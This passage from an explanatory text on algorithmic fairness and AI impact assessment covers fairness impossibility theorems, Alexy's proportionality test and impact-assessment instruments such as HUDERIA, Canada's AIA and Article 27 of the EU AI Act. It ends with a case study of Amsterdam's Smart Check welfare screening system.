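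Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica reporters had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova found support for both claims in data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among them, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) were equal for both groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate (FPR) about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The imbalance persisted at a higher cut-off for "high risk", which some critics preferred because they blamed the imbalance on ProPublica's low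 cut-off.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions:

- calibration within groups: among people in each group with a score of 30%, for example, 30% are ineligible
- balance for the positive class: ineligible people have the same average score in both groups
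- balance for the negative class: eligible people have the same average score in both groups

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the system predicts perfectly. Calibrated scores must add up to the number of ineligible people, which is 200 in group A and 100 in group B. If ineligible people average 0.5 in both groups, their scores add up to 100 in group A and 50 in group B. That leaves 100 to spread over 800 eligible people in group A, an average of 0.125, and 50 to spread over 900 in group B, an average of about 0.056, so eligible people in group A must have higher scores on average.

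Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. Their proof covers any method of assigning scores, so the city would face the same conflict if experienced caseworkers estimated the risks.

### What each side could object to

An eligible applicant in group A can fairly complain that she has done nothing to deserve a higher risk of a home visit than her neighbour in group B.

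Suppose the supplier offers a second version, with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 40% in both groups. It catches the same 180 ineligible people, but 60% of flags are correct in group A (120 of 200) and only 40% in group B (60 of 150), and the number of false alarms in group B rises from 60 to 90. An eligible applicant in group B can fairly ask why the city made her more likely to be wrongly flagged in order to equalize error rates. Investigators who notice the difference will also have a reason to take flags in group A more seriously, which is why Kleinberg and colleagues consider calibration important.

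Cities can also equalise error rates by using a different threshold for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering the threshold for the group with the lower base rate raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, the same as the other group's, but benefits nobody in the other group.

Another option is to flag the same share of each group, which researchers call statistical or demographic parity. A voluntary Dutch guideline for profiling algorithms includes it as a minimum check, according to TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026). Group A makes up half of the city's applicants but two thirds of its flags, so under the guideline the city would have to justify the difference or change the system. The check is useful for raising questions, but parity would be a poor target, since even a perfect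 system would flag 200 people in group A and 100 in group B. Parity also doesn't avoid the conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible when base rates differ.

Philosophers disagree about which measure captures fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that of eleven proposed criteria, only calibration could be necessary. He imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and then go at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts heads whenever the label is above 0.5. In each room 10 of the 20 coins land heads, yet the false positive rate is 30% in one room and 40% in the other, because one room happens to have more coins close to 0.5. The predictions violate every criterion except calibration, though nobody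 has treated anyone unfairly.

Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness. It applies less to the welfare city, as he largely accepts, because rooms have no history of discrimination and he is judging predictions, not the decisions people base on them. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, thinks this distinction is crucial, because whether a score is equally reliable for both groups matters for what to believe about someone, but fairness usually concerns how to treat them. She looks instead at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, and treats a difference between groups as a sign of possible unfairness. The result depends on how the city calculates the ratio. Counting people gives three false positives for every two false negatives in both groups, but dividing FPR by FNR gives 0.38 for group A and 0.17 for group B. Lippert-Rasmussen, in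 *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, disputes even Hedden's remaining criterion, since we don't usually think that a lack of calibration in hiring amounts to unfair bias.

A more practical approach is to ask what happens to the people the system flags. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal FNRs may matter most for a screening test that only triggers a second look, and equal FPRs for a decision to detain someone. The city's flag formally triggers only a second look. But for an applicant who needs the money this week, a home visit and a delay are much closer to a penalty, so the FPR probably matters more here. If the city used the same flags to offer help with the application form, a false alarm would do little harm, and the people the system missed would have more reason to complain. Amsterdam also had to choose a measure for its welfare screening system.

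The city should also check the base rates. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, warns that if police stop more people from one group, that group will be over-represented in crime records, and an AI system will learn the bias. Similarly, if the city randomly investigated twice as many people in group A as in group B, it would record twice as many wrongful payments in group A even if the groups were identical. A system perfectly calibrated to those records could still misestimate the true rate in each group. New investigations of a random sample from both groups would help to show whether the true base rates differ. If they are equal, the mathematical conflict would disappear.

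### Weighing, reflective equilibrium and public deliberation

If the base rates really differ, someone has to choose between the two versions. The simplest method is for an official to weigh the considerations in each case. This lets her take account of details no rule anticipated, such as a local food bank that has just closed. But a colleague might weigh the same facts differently, and an applicant would find it hard to show that either was wrong.

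Reflective equilibrium, a method proposed by the philosopher John Rawls, makes the reasoning easier to examine. People start with their considered judgements about cases and look for principles that fit them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever seems less convincing on reflection. In the narrow form of the method, people mostly make their existing opinions consistent. In the wide form, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories.

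Suppose the official starts with the principle that a flag should be equally reliable in every group, but also judges it wrong that eligible people in group A face more than twice the risk of investigation. To decide which to give up, she imagines that the city only phones flagged applicants to offer help. The gap no longer bothers her much, so she was objecting to the burden. She might revise her principle to say that flags should be equally reliable when they only inform staff, but that eligible people in each group should face a similar risk when a flag imposes a serious burden. The revised principle favours the second version and also applies to cases she hasn't considered.

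According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls wanted people to rely on judgements they make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the result. An official whose budget depends on the savings does have something to gain. The full method is also impossible to carry out, since it would require considering every plausible principle and argument. Two officials could still disagree afterwards, like the two colleagues at the hospital.

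The city could instead ask the public. Whittlestone and colleagues argue that resolving conflicts between groups requires understanding what the affected communities need and value, including which trade-offs they would accept. A residents' panel could compare a version that produces 120 false alarms in group A and 60 in group B with one that produces 80 and 90, which are terms anyone can follow. Most residents never apply for welfare, though, so a panel that mirrors the city might care more about savings than about home visits. Reserving half the seats for applicants would help, but the city would then have decided in advance whose views count for more. The panel's answer also would not bind anyone unless the city council committed to following it.

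### The proportionality test, step by step

Courts in many countries use the proportionality test to decide whether a limit on a right is justified. A Dutch court used this kind of reasoning to assess SyRI, a national system for detecting benefit fraud. In *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, the German legal theorist Alexy divides the test into suitability, necessity and balancing. Borowski explains in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* that some writers treat a legitimate aim as a separate first step.

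The city's aim is to prevent wrongful payments, which is legitimate. Discouraging people from applying would not be.

A measure is suitable if it helps to achieve the aim. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a rule requiring falconers to pass a shooting exam, because being able to shoot did not make them better falconers. The city's first version passes easily because 180 of the 360 flagged people it investigates are ineligible, compared with about 54 of 360 people chosen at random. Alexy notes that few laws fail at this step, since most measures help at least a little.

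A measure is necessary if no equally effective alternative interferes less with the right. The German court overturned a ban on puffed-rice Easter rabbits that shoppers might mistake for chocolate, because a label would have protected shoppers just as well. The screening scheme fails this test if clearer application forms would prevent 180 wrongful payments. If the forms would prevent only 90, the scheme passes even though the forms intrude on nobody, because they are not equally effective.

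The necessity step also can't determine which of the supplier's two versions to use. They catch the same number of ineligible people, but the second is milder for group A and harsher for group B. Alexy's principle works only when one side can gain without the other losing, so the conflict has to be resolved in the balancing step.

In balancing, the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Alexy rates each side as light, moderate or serious, which can be scored as 1, 2 or 4. His Weight Formula multiplies each side's score by the principle's general importance and the reliability of the evidence, then divides the product for the harmed principle by the product for the other. Suppose judges consider the home visits and delayed payments a serious harm (4) and the prevention of 180 mostly small wrongful payments moderately important (2), with everything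 else equal. The result is 4 / 2 = 2, which is greater than 1, so the applicants' rights prevail and the scheme is disproportionate.

The city might then continue to pay applicants during investigations and replace most visits with phone calls. If the judges now rate the interference as light, the result is 0.5 and the scheme passes. If they rate it as moderate, the result is 1, a stalemate, and Alexy would leave the decision to the state. But the city's lawyer could also defend the original scheme by arguing that wrongful payments undermine public support for welfare and that preventing them should be rated 4. If the judges agree, the result for the original scheme is also 1, so it may go ahead.

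### Whether law balances better than ethics

Moraes argues that law, unlike ethics, has courts and regulators that can end a dispute, as well as structured ways of balancing values, such as Alexy's test.

A German satirical magazine once called a paraplegic army officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple", and a lower court ordered it to pay 12,000 marks in damages. Germany's Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression. It overturned the damages for "born murderer" because the phrase was part of a running joke and at most moderately harmful. It found "cripple" seriously harmful and let those damages stand. An ethics committee could have reached the same conclusions, but the magazine and the officer could have ignored them.

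The argument about balancing is weaker. An official can work through all of Alexy's steps without a court, and judges who use them still need moral arguments. Alexy himself makes this point about the second insult, which the court could rate as serious only because it judged the word humiliating. He presents the Weight Formula as a structure for such arguments, in which the numbers stand for claims that someone has to defend.

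Critics think this leaves judges too much freedom. Peixoto, in *Robert Alexy's balancing*, objects that judges decide which principles are at stake, what the legal text means and how much each interest weighs, and may even balance where the legislature has already set a rule. He concludes that the method is incompatible with the rule of law because it does not control these powers. The welfare example supports part of his complaint, since changing one rating from 2 to 4 reversed the result. But the judges would have to state that rating and give reasons for it, so a higher court or a critic could challenge it. That gives an applicant more to contest than when an official weighs everything in her head.

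Ralf Poscher, another critic, suggests that courts could instead prohibit only gross disproportionality or guarantee everyone a minimum. For the city, a minimum might mean that no applicant goes without money for food and rent during an investigation, however much the scheme saves. This would be much easier to check than a balance. Alexy replies that a court would then have to accept a serious interference for a trivial reason as long as everyone still had the minimum. That is a good reason not to rely on a minimum alone, but the city could adopt one and still balance everything above it.

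Some of these criticisms may apply more to Alexy's theory than to how courts reason. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that the theory does not accurately describe the German court's reasoning when it strikes down a statute.

Moraes also holds that fundamental rights cannot be traded off, which is hard to reconcile with his praise for a test that weighs them against other aims. And someone other than a judge often does the legal balancing first. Under EU data protection law, for example, a company that relies on its "legitimate interests" to process personal data weighs those interests against people's rights itself, much as it would in an ethics review, although a regulator or court can later overrule it.

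A court would consider the city's scheme only if somebody brought a case, quite possibly after investigations had begun. Even then, it might find both of the supplier's versions permissible and leave the choice between them to the city.

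## Assessing the impact and deciding whether to deploy

A system has usually affected people by the time a court applies the proportionality test. In an impact assessment, an organisation asks many of the same questions before it uses the system, when it can still easily decide not to. The findings depend a good deal on whose interests the organisation considers.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

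Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and distinguishes three kinds by who holds the interest. Individual harm affects an identifiable person. Collective harm is the sum of similar harms to members of a group, who may never have met. Societal harm sets back an interest that everyone shares, such as fair elections or the rule of law. Her example is biased face recognition, which can wrong one person of colour and, when repeated, many others. It also affects people it never scans, because they have an interest in living in a society that treats its members equally.

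Suppose a police force wants cameras on a city's main square to compare every passing face with a watchlist of 600 wanted people. (In the EU, the AI Act bans police from doing this live except for a few purposes, such as finding missing people.) In this invented example, 40,000 people cross the square each day, and the software wrongly matches two of them, whom officers stop for ten minutes. That is an individual harm to about 730 people a year. If 10,000 of the 40,000 belong to an ethnic minority and one of the two false matches typically comes from that group, its members are three times as likely as everyone else to be wrongly stopped, which is a collective harm. Face recognition in a public square can also do a societal harm that has nothing to do with bias.

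The other 39,998 people notice nothing, but some of them now expect that the police could list everyone who attends a demonstration. If a protest would have drawn 5,000 people and one in ten stays home, each of those 500 misses one afternoon, which most would call a small loss. The loss to the city is larger because politicians see smaller crowds, unpopular causes probably lose the most supporters, and residents who never protest live under a government that hears less from its critics.

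Smuha gives three reasons why individual complaints tend to miss such harms. People may not know a system has harmed them, or may be unable to prove it (the knowledge gap problem). The harm may be too small to justify a challenge (the threshold problem). Or people may accept the system because they benefit from it (the egocentrism problem). All three apply here. The 500 who stayed home never passed a camera, so they have no scan to complain about. Few people would hire a lawyer over one missed protest, and group lawsuits can spread the cost but still need claimants. A shopper who feels safer may accept the cameras, but that doesn't reduce the harm to the protesters.

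EU law has a similar gap. *Collective societal risks*, by Sweden's national trade board, Kommerskollegium, describes the EU's rules as aimed mainly at technical risks, identifiable individual harm and illegal content, whereas many societal risks build up through repetition and scale. An assessor who lists only people with a possible legal complaint will miss the largest harm on the square.

### The steps of an assessment

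The police first describe the use in enough detail that someone could disagree with it: which cameras, at what hours, who can add a name to the watchlist, how long the system keeps unmatched faces, and what an officer does after an alert. They also describe the alternatives. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) asks whether the team considered non-algorithmic options and, if so, why it prefers AI. The police should compare the system with what they already do. If officers found 40 of the 600 wanted people last year without cameras and the supplier predicts 70 with them, the expected benefit is 30 more arrests.

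Assessors next list the people the system would affect. The list should include people on the watchlist, market traders and homeless people, whom the cameras would scan all day, journalists who meet sources in the cafés, and people who will avoid the square. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) recommends particular attention to people who are at disproportionate risk, especially vulnerable, or have little influence over the system's design. It also suggests that assessors consider how their own backgrounds limit what they notice. Officers and engineers who have never been wrongly stopped may well underestimate how bad a stop is. Societal interests need a separate entry because they don't belong to any group on the list.

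The team then rates each harm. The Council of Europe uses four variables: scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long), reversibility and probability. The first three together make up severity. For the square, the ratings might look like this:

| Harm | Scale | Scope | Reversibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful stops | Moderate, or serious if officers use force | About 730 people a year | Good after a short stop, poor after an arrest | Nearly certain |
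| More wrongful stops of minority residents | Serious | A group of 10,000 daily visitors | Slow, because trust takes years to rebuild | High with this supplier's software |
| Smaller demonstrations | Slight for each person, serious for the city | All residents, possibly for years | Poor, since habits may outlast the cameras | Unknown |

A common shortcut is to multiply severity by probability and deal with the highest scores first. This would probably rank the third harm last, because it is slight for each person and nobody knows its probability. The Council of Europe suggests that any method of combining the variables should account for mild effects on many people as well as grave effects on a few, and for wide, long-lasting effects on democracy. An unknown probability isn't necessarily low, either. If the police can't estimate how many people would stay away from a protest, a precaution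 such as keeping the cameras away from demonstrations is better than an invented percentage.

Consultation can correct these ratings. Protest organisers may know whether their members fear cameras, and the police probably don't. UNESCO wants the team to state beforehand how much the answers will influence the project, because once the police have signed the contract, residents can discuss the signs and the opening hours but not whether to have cameras. Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients about its screening system before using it.

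When the team chooses safeguards, the Council of Europe's order of preference is to avoid a harm, then reduce it, then restore people to their earlier position, and only then compensate them. On the square, the police could avoid some of the harm to protest by covering the cameras during demonstrations. Switching off the software is less effective, because people in the crowd can't see whether it is off. Having a second officer compare the photographs before the police stop anyone would reduce false alarms. Deleting the record of a wrongful stop partly restores the person's earlier position, and the police can pay them for the rest. But compensation doesn't work for the societal harm, because there is nobody in particular to pay.

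After the team has rated the remaining harms again, the decision-maker can deploy the system, deploy it on conditions, run a limited trial or reject it. They should write down their reasons, including why the 30 extra arrests are or are not worth the remaining harms.

Finally, the decision needs a review date and a list of changes that would bring the review forward, such as a longer watchlist. If the police add shoplifters and the list grows from 600 to 6,000 names, the software compares each face with ten times as many photographs. At the same settings, it would produce roughly 20 false matches a day instead of two. A review also works better if the cameras go off after 12 months unless the city council votes to keep them, because the police then have to show that the cameras work. Otherwise, a busy council may never review them.

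### Who must use each instrument

The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero developed the Human Rights, Ethical and Social Impact Assessment (HRESIA), which no law requires anyone to use. In its first part, assessors rate the risk to each human right separately, so that a benefit to one right can't hide damage to another. In the second, experts examine ethical and social questions that vary from place to place and are hard to put in a questionnaire, such as whether a city's residents would accept cameras where they hold their festivals.

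HUDERIA is also voluntary. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has a treaty that requires its parties to manage AI risks, but they can use HUDERIA, adapt it or choose another method. Of these instruments, HUDERIA deals most directly with societal harm, since assessors look for effects on democracy and the rule of law as well as on human rights. In an early triage, a team can conclude that a system is harmless enough to need no further study or that nobody should build it. To help it decide, the team uses the risks it has already identified to consider "zero questions", such as whether existing methods would solve the problem better and whether there are enough staff and money to control those risks.

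UNESCO wrote its assessment mainly for officials who buy AI systems. They can send parts of it to bidders, use the answers to choose a supplier and write those answers into the contract. An early set of questions covers social scoring and mass surveillance, which UNESCO's recommendation rejects. The team has to say whether it intends either use and whether somebody else could adapt the system for one. The second question is harder for the police, because cameras that look for 600 people have to scan everyone.

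The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the federal departments it covers to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the final results before an automated decision system goes into production. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75%, and Level IV (very high) anything above that.

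Suppose a project scores 93 risk points, or 55%, which puts it in Level III. With 62 mitigation points, the deduction lowers its score to 79 points, or 47%, and moves it to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it stays in Level III. The level determines the safeguards, including the type of peer review and how much human involvement is required. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps manage employment insurance work report a score of 30 and Level I, at which the department doesn't have to get a peer review or notify the people affected.

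The weights are debatable, since questions about data are worth up to 55 points and those about impact up to 52. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no other risk points would score 31%, which is "moderate". No real system would look quite like that, but the example shows that a serious effect on people can count for less than one might expect. A worse problem is that the Treasury Board tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a department that hasn't investigated a risk may get a lower score than one that has.

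The fifth instrument is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the EU AI Act. The obligation applies from 2 December 2027, after lawmakers postponed the Act's main high-risk duties. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows who must carry one out before first using a high-risk system: public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The deployer must describe:

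- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how human oversight will work
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints

The welfare city would have to do this, and could draw on an earlier assessment of a similar case. The European Union's July 2026 amendment to the Act also lets deployers cite or copy relevant parts of the data protection impact assessment that many of them must write anyway. This saves work, but a team that copies most of its text from that assessment could easily overlook harms that have little to do with data. Article 27 also covers risks to "natural persons or groups". The police could include a fall in attendance at demonstrations as a risk to protesters' freedom of assembly, but nothing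 on the article's list would prompt them to consider the effect on the city as a whole.

| Instrument | Who must use it | What assessors examine | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRESIA | Nobody | Each human right separately, then local ethical and social concerns | Whoever commissions it |
| HUDERIA | Nobody | Risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | The organisation; publication is a suggestion |
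| Ethical Impact Assessment | Nobody, unless a government requires it | Alternatives, banned uses and each UNESCO principle | The buyer and perhaps bidders; UNESCO encourages publication |
| Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Canadian federal departments covered by the directive | 106 scored questions on risk and mitigation | The public |
| Article 27 assessment | Public bodies, providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Six items about the use, the people at risk and the safeguards | A market surveillance authority; often a public summary |

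The last entry has an exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Public authorities normally put a summary of their findings in a public EU database, but for these systems the database entry goes in a restricted section and omits the summary. If the cameras on the square fell under one of the Act's exceptions, a regulator would receive the results, but the residents would not find even a summary in the database.

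### What allows an assessment to end in refusal

An assessment can only stop a project if somebody has decided in advance what result would stop it. The city council might decide not to install the cameras if a test shows that any ethnic group is more than 1.5 times as likely as another to be wrongly matched, or if the police can't keep the cameras covered during demonstrations. The figures above give a ratio of three, so the project fails the first condition. If the council had chosen a limit only after the test, somebody would probably have argued that this ratio was tolerable because the numbers were small. UNESCO's form has a space for the "extreme cases" that would justify stopping a system immediately, though the project team fills it in. The council's rule should also treat missing evidence in the opposite way to Canada's scoring, by stopping the project if the supplier won't provide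 error rates for each group.

The assessor should not depend on the project. A consultant who is hired by the police and hopes for more work from them has a reason to recommend extra safeguards instead of advising against deployment. The city could have its audit office choose and pay the assessor. Canada's peer review requirement provides some independence. However, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) accepts reviewers from third-party vendors as well as from governments, universities and civil society organisations, so the reviewers' independence depends partly on whom the department picks.

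Publishing the assessment lets outsiders find mistakes, but only if it is published before the decision and includes the reasoning. If a resident reads that the software makes two false matches a day, and that half of them involve a quarter of the visitors, she can work out the unequal risk herself and raise it with her councillor. She can't do much with a report that says only that false matches are "few".

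Someone whose career does not depend on the project must also have the power to stop it. None of the five instruments gives an outsider a veto. Canada requires more safeguards at higher levels, but the Treasury Board does not treat even Level IV as a bar to deployment. Under Article 27, the deployer must notify the authority of its results but does not have to wait for approval. The Act requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, but only once they are using it. EU data protection law goes further by requiring an organisation to consult the data protection regulator before it starts if a high risk to people's rights remains after safeguards. A city that wants a veto can create one, for example by requiring a council vote before the police sign anything.

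### How often assessments change or stop projects

There seem to be no published counts of how often AI impact assessments have changed or stopped a project. Canada should be the best place to look because its departments have to publish their assessments, but compliance was poor at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported early in the scheme that there had been only one submission, from the Treasury Board itself. Departments have published more since then, but their assessments are hard to compare over time because the criteria and scoring have changed (World Privacy Forum, 2024).

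Even a complete set of published Canadian assessments would reveal little about decisions not to deploy. Departments must publish the final results before a system goes into production, so a project they abandon at the design stage may leave no public record. Someone counting the published assessments would find mostly projects that went ahead, and could wrongly conclude that assessment never stops a project.

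UNESCO's pilots in Latin America provide some evidence about what assessment changes. Apolitical's *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI* describes assessments of the city of Bogotá's chatbot for residents, systems at five public bodies in Peru for uses from farming to energy regulation, and a Paraguayan company's chatbot for its own data. Teams typically needed one or two half-day sessions. They reported that the assessment led them to examine matters they had ignored, and in Bogotá it raised practical questions about residents' data and how the chatbot was governed. But there is no published record of what anyone then changed in these systems. The clearest documented result is that UNESCO is revising the assessment. Because the evidence comes from participants' own accounts, it better supports the claim that assessment starts useful conversations than the claim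 that it protects people.

Article 27 has no track record yet. Amsterdam did abandon its welfare screening system, but only after a live trial.

### Whether assessment helps bad projects to start

Critics worry that impact assessment makes projects that should never have begun look acceptable. Most of the questions are about how to use the system well, so a team that spends three months describing cameras, listing risks and choosing safeguards is in effect improving the proposal. When residents later object, the police chief can reply that the force has carried out a full assessment, which sounds like approval even if no outsider approved the project. Canada's scores might make this worse because "Level II, moderate impact" looks like a measurement, although Research Money noted criticism that the score leaves room for interpretation.

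The usual defence of an assessment is that it creates a record other people can use. If the police predicted two false matches a day and there are nine, a journalist can report the difference. A lawyer for someone wrongly arrested can show that the force knew about the unequal error rates. At the review, the council can check whether the safeguards the police promised exist. Without an assessment, the force could say that nobody had foreseen these problems.

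This reply is good when the record is public and specific, but it fails when the record is secret. In the EU, secrecy is most likely in policing and border control, where a mistake can deprive people of their liberty and the societal harm may be large. To address part of the problem, Smuha borrows from environmental law and proposes mandatory assessments open to public comment, independent monitoring of AI's effects on society, and rights to information and access to court for people who can't show that a system harmed them individually. A resident who stayed away from the protest could then ask to see the assessment and challenge it.

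Even a public record does not fully resolve the critics' objections, because it mostly helps after the cameras are up. The order of the work makes some difference. If the council considers the alternatives and sets its stop rule before the police write anything about safeguards, refusal is still a realistic option and nobody has spent three months on the plan. If the contract is already signed and nobody can cancel it, the critics are probably right, and the council should call the document a risk management plan so that nobody mistakes it for a decision about whether to deploy.

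## A full example: Amsterdam's welfare screening system

Amsterdam's welfare department took most of the steps that ethics frameworks recommend when it developed a screening system called Smart Check. Staff began designing it in 2019. They assessed its impact, tested it for bias, asked welfare recipients for advice and tried it on live applications in 2023, after which the city abandoned it. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, presents the project as a test of whether responsible-AI guidance works in practice. The city gave the newsroom's reporters code and documents as soon as they asked, so outsiders know far more about Smart Check than about most systems of its kind.

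In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks every welfare application and can send suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced, and the investigation can delay payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city welfare policy adviser, in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

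Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted the system to show less bias than its caseworkers and to lead to fewer investigations, with problems found in a higher share of them. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year. But Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main purpose as keeping people out of debt, since recipients must repay benefits they were not entitled to. Officials also wanted to avoid a repeat of the national childcare benefits scandal.

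### The model and its training data

The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate contributions from applicants' characteristics, so that staff could see what raised a score. The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for ethnicity such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigation.

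The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. City staff had decided which of those cases were worth investigating, and the city admits that their labels were open to subjective interpretation, so the model could have learned any bias in them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the most detailed audit of the system, shows that more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. This difference probably caused much of the trouble in the pilot.

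### The welfare recipients' advice

In late 2021 the team presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. According to a summary of the advice on Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, members considered it discriminatory to treat someone's year of birth as a sign of risk, and objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. They also thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

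The 3% figure covers only fraud, while Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes. But if caseworkers flagged about 7% of people and investigators found nothing in over half of those cases, the share with a confirmed problem was probably not much higher than 3%.

The team reduced the number of characteristics, removed age, and continued the project. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, thinks the council would never have approved it because "there was too much emotion" about the benefits system. That may be true of some members, but their argument about proportionality was calm, and removing age did not address it. Members could get the model changed through the consultation, but they could not stop the city from building it.

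### The measure of fairness the city chose

Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags in the group | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to find | 25.86% | 43.88% |

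Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the share of flags that were wrong, where Dutch applicants did worse.

The base rate for each group, meaning the share of applicants worth investigating, can be calculated from the same figures. The model wrongly flagged 13.70% of all Dutch applicants, which was 25.86% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to find. So about 53% of Dutch applicants had nothing to find and 47% were worth investigating. For non-Dutch applicants, the base rate comes to about 60%. An imperfect model can't equalise every error rate when base rates differ, so the city had to decide which error rates mattered most.

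The city chose the second row of the table, which researchers call the false positive share. Officials had considered what an investigation does to someone who has done nothing wrong, and they wanted each group to bear the same share of that burden. They rejected the third row because they thought it was about the efficiency of the predictions rather than the harm to vulnerable groups.

The reasoning is humane, but the measure doesn't quite fit it. If the city had achieved its goal, it might have wrongly flagged 15 of every 100 people in each group. Among 100 Dutch applicants, investigators would have had nothing to find on 53, so each of those 53 would have had a 28% chance of a false alarm. Among 100 non-Dutch applicants, that was true of only 40, and their chance would have been 38%. Blameless non-Dutch applicants would therefore have faced a higher risk even though the two groups were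 flagged wrongly at the same rate. The fourth row measures that risk directly.

The table also suggests that the first model was weak. It sorted about 60% of Dutch applicants and about 58% of non-Dutch applicants correctly. Flagging every non-Dutch applicant in this data would have been right slightly more often than the model was, though it would have defeated the purpose of screening.

### Reweighting the data

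For a more realistic test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

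The city also measured the errors of its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing an algorithm. Caseworkers had the opposite tendency to the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

To correct this, the team gave some past cases more weight in training and others less. Suppose investigators had found problems with 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 48 of 100 Western ones. If each of the 60 counts as 0.9 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.15, the non-Western group counts as 54 problem cases and 46 others. Adjusting the weights in the opposite direction for the Western group can bring it to 54 as well. Characteristics that distinguish the two groups are then less useful to the model for predicting which cases have problems.

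In the next tests, the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, as did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Internal tests also showed that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had tried to correct only the bias related to nationality, and the city had not checked how the model treated parents. Full-time parents whose applications had no problems were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse Reports found that their disadvantage had grown. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew substantially.

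Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it concludes that reducing bias under one definition will "always" increase it under another. The fairness theorems rule out perfect equality on certain combinations of measures, but they don't prevent a better model from reducing every gap at once.

For example, imagine a model that flags 40 of every 100 Dutch applicants and 50 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, with 10 wrong flags in each group. If the base rates stay at 47% and 60%, the four gaps in the table change as follows:

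| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | First model | Imagined model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 points | 10 points |
| Wrongly flagged, whole group | 4 points | 0 points |
| Wrong among those flagged | 6 points | 5 points |
| Wrongly flagged, nothing to find | 18 points | 6 points |

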